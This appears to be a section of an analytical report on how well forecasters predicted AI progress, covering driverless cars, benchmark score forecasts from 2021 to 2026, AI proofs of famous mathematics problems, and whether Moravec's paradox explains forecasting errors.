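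Forecasters may have underestimated the problem of rare but dangerous mistakes because demonstrations hardly ever reveal it. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles on average. A 20-mile demonstration would have a 99.8 percent chance of showing none. Waymo's safety figures imply that human drivers would have one injury crash about every 263,000 miles, so if every mistake injured someone, the car would have injury crashes about 26 times as often as a human driver.

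A company has to drive about $3n$ miles without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its cars fail less than once every $n$ miles, because $(1 - 1/n)^{3n}$ is about 0.05. For injury crashes, that distance is almost 800,000 miles. When Brin made his five-year forecast in September 2012, Google's cars had driven about 300,000 miles, always with a person ready to take over.

Regulation explains little of the wait for a first driverless service. Arizona welcomed driverless tests from 2015, and Waymo was running cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel by late 2017. Waymo took three more years to open that service to everyone, although the state was not preventing it. California is stricter, but most companies there never got far enough for a refusal to matter. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permission to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and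 only six have received permission to test without one.

Permits have probably mattered more for expansion. CBS News reports that after one California agency approved Waymo's extension to San Diego, the company still needed approval from a second. Such rules can delay expansion by months, or by years in places that don't allow driverless cars at all.

Cost is harder to separate from reliability, because the company has to pay a person to handle every situation that a car can't. Brooks therefore expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money. Development is also extremely expensive. Ford closed its driverless car venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. All three causes were involved in Cruise's case, starting with a rare situation that one of its cars handled badly. In October 2023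 the car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not open about what had happened. California withdrew Cruise's permits, and General Motors later decided that the business was not worth the money.

Regulation and cost explain even less of the delay in household robots. People don't need a licence to run a robot in their kitchen, and many families already spend more than $20,000 on a car. Safety rules do slow the deployment of some humanoids, because the usual emergency stop cuts the power and a two-legged robot may then fall on somebody. But even without those rules, no company would have a robot that could reliably do most household chores.

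## How far have forecasters underestimated mathematics, coding and test scores since 2021?

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on written tests, most of all in mathematics, where their forecasts were far too low in 2021 and again in 2026. Between those years, some forecasts were close and a few were too high.

Most of these forecasts are about benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters predict what score machines will reach by a given date, rather than when machines will be able to do a given task. Predicting too low a score is the same kind of error as predicting too late a date, because in both cases machines improved faster than the forecaster expected.

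### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90 percent range? |
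|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising photographs that someone has subtly altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

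Scores on mathematics and general knowledge far exceeded the forecasts, scores on video slightly exceeded them, and scores on resistance to altered images fell short. The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected 52 percent by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3 percent in June 2022. The horizon ratio is about 0.23, close to the 0.27 for the Putnam competition in the 2016 survey.

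Google released the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked slightly too high, because the previous record was about 7 percent. But the forecast for 2023 was only 21 percent, so the error would have become clear within a year.

The forecasters may not have been trying very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. A forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, provides a better check. Steinhardt had paid the group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, with no such limits on uncertainty. It gave only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 percent by then, and Minerva reached that score four years early.

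The researchers who made the MATH benchmark also expected slow progress. Accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, so they thought substantial progress would need better algorithms. But hardly anyone had tried the test yet, and a low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence that it will stay hard. The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its introduction.

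Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, after seeing Minerva, and did much better. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters still underestimated progress. This is plausible, but the evidence in 2023 was limited to one researcher's two forecasts and a tournament whose own forecasts were not yet due.

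Steinhardt's forecast for the MATH benchmark did not allow calculators. Weeks after its 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3 percent, so his forecast would have looked too low with a looser rule and a slightly later deadline.

### The 2022 tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to results that AI later achieved.

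| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth 42 points. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, which translate to Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Metaculus forecasters were also too pessimistic. After Minerva, they shortened their forecast for an Olympiad gold from about ten years away to about seven, or roughly 2029.

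The superforecasters were slow to take in news. They gave their first answers at about the time Minerva scored 50.3 percent on MATH, and they were 95 percent sure that the best score in 2024 would be below 55 percent. Some had probably answered before they heard of Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts in the later stage, but not by enough.

These four misses aren't independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models would improve.

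Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

This reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend would not necessarily have predicted the AI results, because the trend on the MATH benchmark was nearly flat when Steinhardt's contest began.

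The participants made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

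The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about their own fields, not just better knowledge of language models.

### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people for forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. The group was unusual in that most had some experience in AI, typically five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

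Five of the questions were about benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
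| FrontierMath: very hard problems with answers a program can check | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

While forecasts for FrontierMath were still being collected, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of about 24 percent, up from 2 percent. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) shows that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it, so the two errors largely cancelled out. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters from before the announcement and 275, about two thirds of the total, from after it.

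On Cybench, many forecasters expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model that is good at hacking contests attracts scrutiny. Others thought the test was hard and didn't extend the existing trend. For SWE-bench Verified, they reasoned that companies were training models specifically for it and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass 50 percent. These were sensible reasons to expect a high score, but the best model reached only about 81 percent. Faulty questions may have lowered its score a little, although Epoch AI doubts that they explain the whole gap. 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI tested, so only about a third of the problems the best model failed were clearly within reach.

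OSWorld is harder to interpret. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score came from a partly different test.

Forecasters also answered four more questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60 percent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65 percent for the same rise in autonomy, and both happened. It was only 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many forecasters had focused on whether a model could invent a new kind of threat, and gave too little weight to how much it could help a beginner with a known one. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could grade that question. The Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time.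 But three questions are very few, and they were partly about how OpenAI would choose to rate itself.

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey included an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Even if forecasters had started from the correct figure and expected it to triple, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

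By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

Some respondents gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the result. About 87 percent of these ranges contained the result for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70 percent did for Cybench, and only 58 percent did for revenue. Respondents therefore judged their uncertainty reasonably well on most of the benchmarks.

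#### A scenario that ran too fast

The clearest recent overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI systems automating AI research in 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon after. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the events it describes would take about 1.5 times as long to arrive as forecast.

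In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score reached 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The 65 percent depends on how the group combined its predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group had also published an incorrect graph for coding. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of that graph but 1.04 times the pace of a corrected one, so the grade for coding depends on which version counts as the forecast.

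### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey. In 2025 she overestimated almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. In mid-January 2026 she published ten predictions about what AI would do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks an 80 percent chance and five harder ones a 20 percent chance. She scored the predictions on 13 August, with help from two AI models, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026).

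| Area | Task at 80 percent | In August | Task at 20 percent | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass at a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
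| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |

Cotra judged that AI progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

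The count alone is less dramatic, since someone who gives these odds expects five of the ten tasks to be done by the end of the year, and about four were done by mid-August. That could mean the forecaster was slightly too cautious or well calibrated. Her estimate of 30 to 50 percent is a judgement about timing, and ten tasks are too few to establish it firmly.

The evidence is stronger in mathematics. Every model that reached gold at the 2025 Olympiad failed problem 6, but a year later several AI systems scored 42 out of 42. By August, AI had also settled more than a dozen open questions, with programs checking the proofs. Several people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its work well enough to write the journal paper alone, so she called that prediction beaten only in spirit.

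Cotra's forecast about coding was also too low, though her forecasts the year before had been too high on most benchmarks. METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, and in her original post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she considered this clearly too conservative.

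### Has the underestimation shrunk?

Forecasts of scores on existing benchmarks have probably become more accurate since 2021. The 2021 forecast for MATH was almost 38 percentage points too low after less than a year. In the 2025 survey, the largest error was 20 points, two of the five median forecasts were nearly exact, and one was too high.

Some of the improvement comes from who was answering, though. Hypermind's forecasters were generalists, while AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media and attracted people who already expected rapid progress. We don't know how such a group would have done in 2021. AI Digest's forecasters also looked only a year ahead, whereas the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead. A fair test would ask similar people the same questions over the same length of time, and nobody seems to have done this.

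Forecasters have also shown little sign of lasting improvement. Steinhardt was surprised by progress on MATH and later forecast it well, but only after a huge jump had shown him how fast scores could rise. Forecasts for 2025 were often too high, and then progress in mathematics in 2026 exceeded almost everyone's forecasts. If forecasters mainly react to the latest surprise, they will do well in years that resemble the previous one and badly when progress speeds up or slows down.

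### Is it confined to tasks with checkable answers?

In mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the successes. It would make sense if AI improved fastest on such tasks and forecasters underestimated it most there.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews forecasts on 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, by an amount that could be chance.

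Prieto was cautious about what this means because some of the computing questions were about large scientific supercomputers, which have little to do with training AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release, when revenue from AI was much lower.

Later results don't fit well with the idea that forecasters underestimate progress specifically on tasks with checkable answers. Adversarial CIFAR-10's altered images have correct labels and SWE-bench Verified's software tests run automatically, yet scores on both fell short of the forecasts. But forecasters greatly underestimated AI revenue, which depends on what customers will pay for, and AI's help with biological weapons, which is hard to measure with a simple test. The most extreme underestimates were still in mathematics.

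Whether a task's answer can be checked seems to predict AI's performance better than it predicts forecasters' errors. AI still can't organise a wedding, but Cotra gave it only a 20 percent chance, so her forecast looks fine. She also warned that she had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The journal paper shows how much checkability can matter within a single domain. AI was ready to prove the theorem, which a program can check, before everyone agreed that it could write the explanation, which needs a human reader.

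### The mathematics of 2026

In the first half of the year, AI was solving problems that specialists knew but most of the public didn't. One was problem 1196 on a list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed it in 1966. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Nature reports that people who had tried it began by rephrasing it in terms of probability, while OpenAI's GPT solved it in its original form, revealing a link between number theory and probability.

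By July AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when polynomial functions can be reversed. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the result unnerved the profession.

In September OpenAI's internal model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. People had solved only one of them before. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version of the problem allows an outside force to push the fluid, provided the force is mathematically smooth. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI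 denied this. The dispute affects credit for the idea but not the date of the proof.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, followed on 20 November. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it the next day and confirmed the proof.

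Alpöge had directed Claude towards combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances covers less than six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November.

#### The forecasts it overturned

Few people expected this in 2026. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself, although Claude had just made an advance on a related question about primes. That was a fair description at the time, but it gave little indication of what would happen in the next three months.

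The table lists the forecasts that gave a date. Its figures come from Metaculus, Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*, a transcript of an interview with the founders of the mathematical AI company Harmonic.

| Forecaster | Made | Problem | Date | Signed error |
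|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic's founders | About 2024 | Navier–Stokes | 2026 | 0 |
| Harmonic's founders | About 2024 | Riemann hypothesis | 2029 | −3 |
| Metaculus, 61 forecasters | November 2025 | Next Millennium problem | 2031 | −5 |
| Metaculus, 21 forecasters | November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis | 2059 | −33 |
| Metaculus, separate question | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 2040s | −14 to −23 |
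| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 2050 | −24 |
| Metaculus, separate question | November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | −9 |

The November 2025 forecast for the Riemann hypothesis has a horizon ratio of about 0.03, since forecasters expected to wait 34 years and waited one. This is far more extreme than the ratio for MATH or the Putnam. The ratio for the late 2026 forecasts is close to zero, but that isn't very informative, because any forecast made days before a surprise will have a ratio near zero.

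Some of these forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's real expectation in November was probably earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Only 21 people contributed to the 2059 forecast. The model was also unreleased, so forecasters outside Anthropic couldn't see how capable it was.

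People with access to Claude would not have got the right answer by asking it. When someone asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". It later said its main mistake was not considering that the person might be asking because the proof already existed.

Harmonic's founders came closest, and their optimism was much more accurate than outsiders' caution. They were selling mathematical AI, so they had a reason to be optimistic, as did the executives who promised driverless cars. They also said in passing, and without much confidence, that Navier–Stokes "might be 2026".

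Other forecasts about the Millennium problems were right or too optimistic. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters had put the chance at 58 percent by January 2025. That was a good forecast, from a much larger crowd than the one that forecast 2059. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did.

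A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), may stay open for years. It asks when an AI will solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because of Alpöge's guidance, and journals can take years to review long papers.

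Several well-known statements about AI and the Riemann hypothesis included no date. In September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve it. The same year Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that if an AI ever proved it, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Both evidently thought an AI proof was a remote prospect, or at least an extreme one.

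The Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than anyone believed. That would explain the early proof, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts, because judging the difficulty was part of the task. The choice of problem also makes the proof unusually good evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about dangerous AI, argues in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that people had named the hypothesis for decades as the result to watch for, so a sceptic can't say that the model succeeded on whichever problems happened to suit it. A sceptic could say that about the 722 manuscripts on open problems that OpenAI released in October.

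Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders on a real-money prediction market raised the odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low but the jump was an overreaction. Traders also gave a 16 percent chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, which he considers too high.

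## Does Moravec's paradox explain the errors, or do they reflect which tasks get forecast?

People often explain forecasters' errors by Moravec's paradox, the idea that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving. The paradox fits the forecasts for household robots, which were too early, and those for the Putnam competition, which were too late. It doesn't fit Simon's forecast for an important theorem or the RAND panel's for translation, because these were symbolic tasks and the predicted dates were decades too early. Some of the paradox's reputation may come from the tasks people choose to discuss, although a biased choice of tasks can't by itself make a forecast wrong.

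### What Moravec claimed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made the parts of the brain that do this very efficient. People rarely notice these skills because everybody has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives arithmetic as an extreme example. William Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi in 1873 after years of work, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than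 a billion digits.

Moravec considered common sense and intuitive problem solving hard for machines, along with perception. Machines matched people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought", such as chess and proving theorems. His claim was therefore more limited than the popular saying that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers.

He also estimated how much computing power perception needs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

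$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

Moravec estimated that matching a retina takes $10^9$ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at $10^{14}$. In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got $10^{13}$, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). Until around 1990, the computers in AI laboratories managed about $10^6$, a thousandth of the speed needed to match a retina. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed better theories.

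Moravec's hardware forecast was good, but his robot forecast was much worse. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion operations a second by 2020 or 2030, and graphics cards costing under $1,000 passed that speed in 2017. In 1991 he expected robots between 2000 and 2010 that could climb stairs, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Nobody sells such a robot in 2026, so his horizon ratio is at least 1.8 even if we use the last year of his range. He thought a billion calculations a second would be enough for these robots, and ordinary computers could do that by about 2000. He expected physical skills too early even though he knew about the paradox.

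The economist Robin Hanson had already questioned this reliance on hardware. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, he pointed out that researchers in fields where progress was slow usually blamed the amount of knowledge they had to encode, not a lack of computing power. If they were right, faster computers alone would not make robots competent.

### Epoch AI's version

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), published by Epoch AI, gives a more detailed argument. It starts by estimating how much the brain computes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. That is equivalent to $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ calculations a second, roughly what one modern AI chip can do.

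Erdil then argues that evolution can't have specified the brain's connections one by one, because storing one number for each would take about 100 terabytes and the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's structure, basic instincts and way of learning, and each person has to learn their other skills.

A person's learning over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, takes $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ calculations. Leading AI systems use at least that much computing and far more data. Erdil concludes that if people are still better at a task, the brain must have a better algorithm for it.

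Evolution should have improved the brain's algorithms most for skills that are old and that strongly affect survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it helps little when nobody else is. Reasoning is too recent to meet the first condition.

This also suggests why people misjudge difficulty. They call a task hard if the best performers are far better than the average person. But evolution tends to leave little variation in skills that matter a lot for survival, so almost everyone does them well and they seem easy. Erdil therefore treats a wide gap between the best and average performers with equal training as a sign that machines will do the task relatively early.

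He expected machines to take over these kinds of work before others:

- abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he thought their jobs required less manual skill.

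Two years later, the forecast about mathematics looks excellent. The forecast about software was also right, but it was easier to make because AI was already writing a lot of code in 2024. It is too early to judge the forecast about management. The forecast about novels is the weakest so far, because no machine-written novel is known to have become a bestseller, even though there is plenty of text to learn from and authors differ enormously in skill.

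Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the same ideas to about 19,000 work tasks. Three AI models scored each task on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how hard the necessary knowledge is to put into words, and whether the brain has a better algorithm. Management and science scored as most exposed to automation, and construction, farming and maintenance as least exposed. This agrees with Erdil, but it isn't an independent test because the models' instructions were based on his theory. The instructions even gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data.

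### Did anyone test the paradox on a fair sample?

In January 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had ever tested the paradox. He pointed out that researchers ignore most possible tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and machines, so nobody finds them interesting. Predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, so few serious researchers try. The remaining tasks include football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for machines.

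An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks in the world and researchers discuss 100 of them.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 400 tasks, 10 discussed | 100 tasks, 40 discussed |
| **Hard for people** | 100 tasks, 40 discussed | 400 tasks, 10 discussed |

Half the tasks are easy for people and half are easy for machines, so the correlation is the share of tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, minus the share that are easy for only one. Across all tasks it is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, but selection reverses it to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 among the tasks researchers discuss.

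In this example, researchers are 16 times as likely to discuss a task if its difficulty differs between people and machines. If they were only four times as likely, the correlation would be zero.

The example shows only that selection could create the paradox. Nobody knows the real numbers, and there is no obvious way to count tasks, since catching a ball could be one task or a thousand. Narayanan's objection is also stronger against the popular saying than against Moravec. Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement, so a machine that plays noughts and crosses doesn't contradict him.

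A recent experiment supports Narayanan's general point that the choice of tasks matters. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five kinds, such as sudoku and mazes. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models wrote while reasoning. Within each kind, the puzzles that were harder for people were mostly harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When the researchers pooled all the puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for the models, while mazes were the hardest for the models.

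A study could have contradicted the paradox by using only sudoku, or confirmed it by comparing arithmetic with mazes. But Wang and colleagues chose their puzzles because each had several correct answers, not because they expected people and machines to differ, so the negative correlation isn't simply a result of the selection Narayanan describes. Five kinds of puzzle are still far too few to represent all tasks.

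*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long computer tasks, found more agreement between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours, 76 percent were also hard for AI systems. Of those that would take less than half an hour, 44 percent were hard for AI and only 11 percent were easy. Some of these shorter tasks needed quick perception, such as closing a pop-up window that keeps moving. An AI system that relies on occasional screenshots will click where the window used to be. Moravec's point about perception therefore held for some of the shorter tasks, even though the longer ones were harder for both people and AI.

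Researchers who design tests also look for weaknesses. *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand what people think and feel, found that models did well on most of the tasks on which human experts agreed. On a few tasks, models scored below 30 percent even though the experts agreed completely, which the paper attributes to Moravec's paradox. The lowest scores were on new types of task that the researchers had introduced. These weaknesses are real, but a test designed to find them can't show how common they are.

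### The same problem in lists of forecasts

Forecast lists are also biased samples of tasks. People don't ask experts when machines will do things they can already do, and they rarely ask about tasks that seem hopeless. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates for seven games but only two tasks that involved handling objects. They gave no date for drone racing, in which an AI-controlled drone from the University of Zurich beat champion human pilots in 2023. One more early success like that on the list would have made experts seem less prone to overestimating machines' physical skills.

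Combining lists from different decades also counts slow problems more often than fast ones. Suppose somebody predicts every five years that a task is ten years away. If machines first do it after 20 years, two forecasts will have been too early, one exactly right and one too late. If it takes 60 years, ten will have been too early, one exactly right and one too late. The slower task produces five times as many too-early forecasts, although it is still only one problem. Household robots have this effect on the record because the RAND panel, Moravec and Kurzweil all expected them too early, while chess disappeared from the lists after 1997.

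Benchmarks may have the opposite bias. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that researchers tend to build tests that are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easier to train for. They may also choose subjects in which they expect progress soon. If so, benchmark forecasts since 2021 cover an unusually fast-moving part of AI, and more of them will have been too low than if researchers had chosen tasks at random.

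The choice of tasks can't explain individual errors, however. The 2016 respondents placed the milestone for the Putnam mathematics competition 26 years too late, and they would have been just as wrong if the list had included more robot tasks. Grace and her colleagues also chose the tasks before anyone knew the outcomes, so they couldn't have picked them for their surprising results. The choice of tasks is still a good reason not to generalise from two robot tasks to all physical skills.

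### Is open-ended reasoning still hard?

Narayanan also argued that Moravec was wrong about reasoning. Symbolic reasoning programs from the 1970s worked only in closed domains, such as chess, that have a complete set of rules. He wrote that AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended domains, such as law and scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". He suggested that the difficulty might be a lack of verifiers, or ways to check an answer quickly and accurately. A program can play millions of chess games and learn who won each one, but no one can judge a million legal arguments that quickly and accurately.

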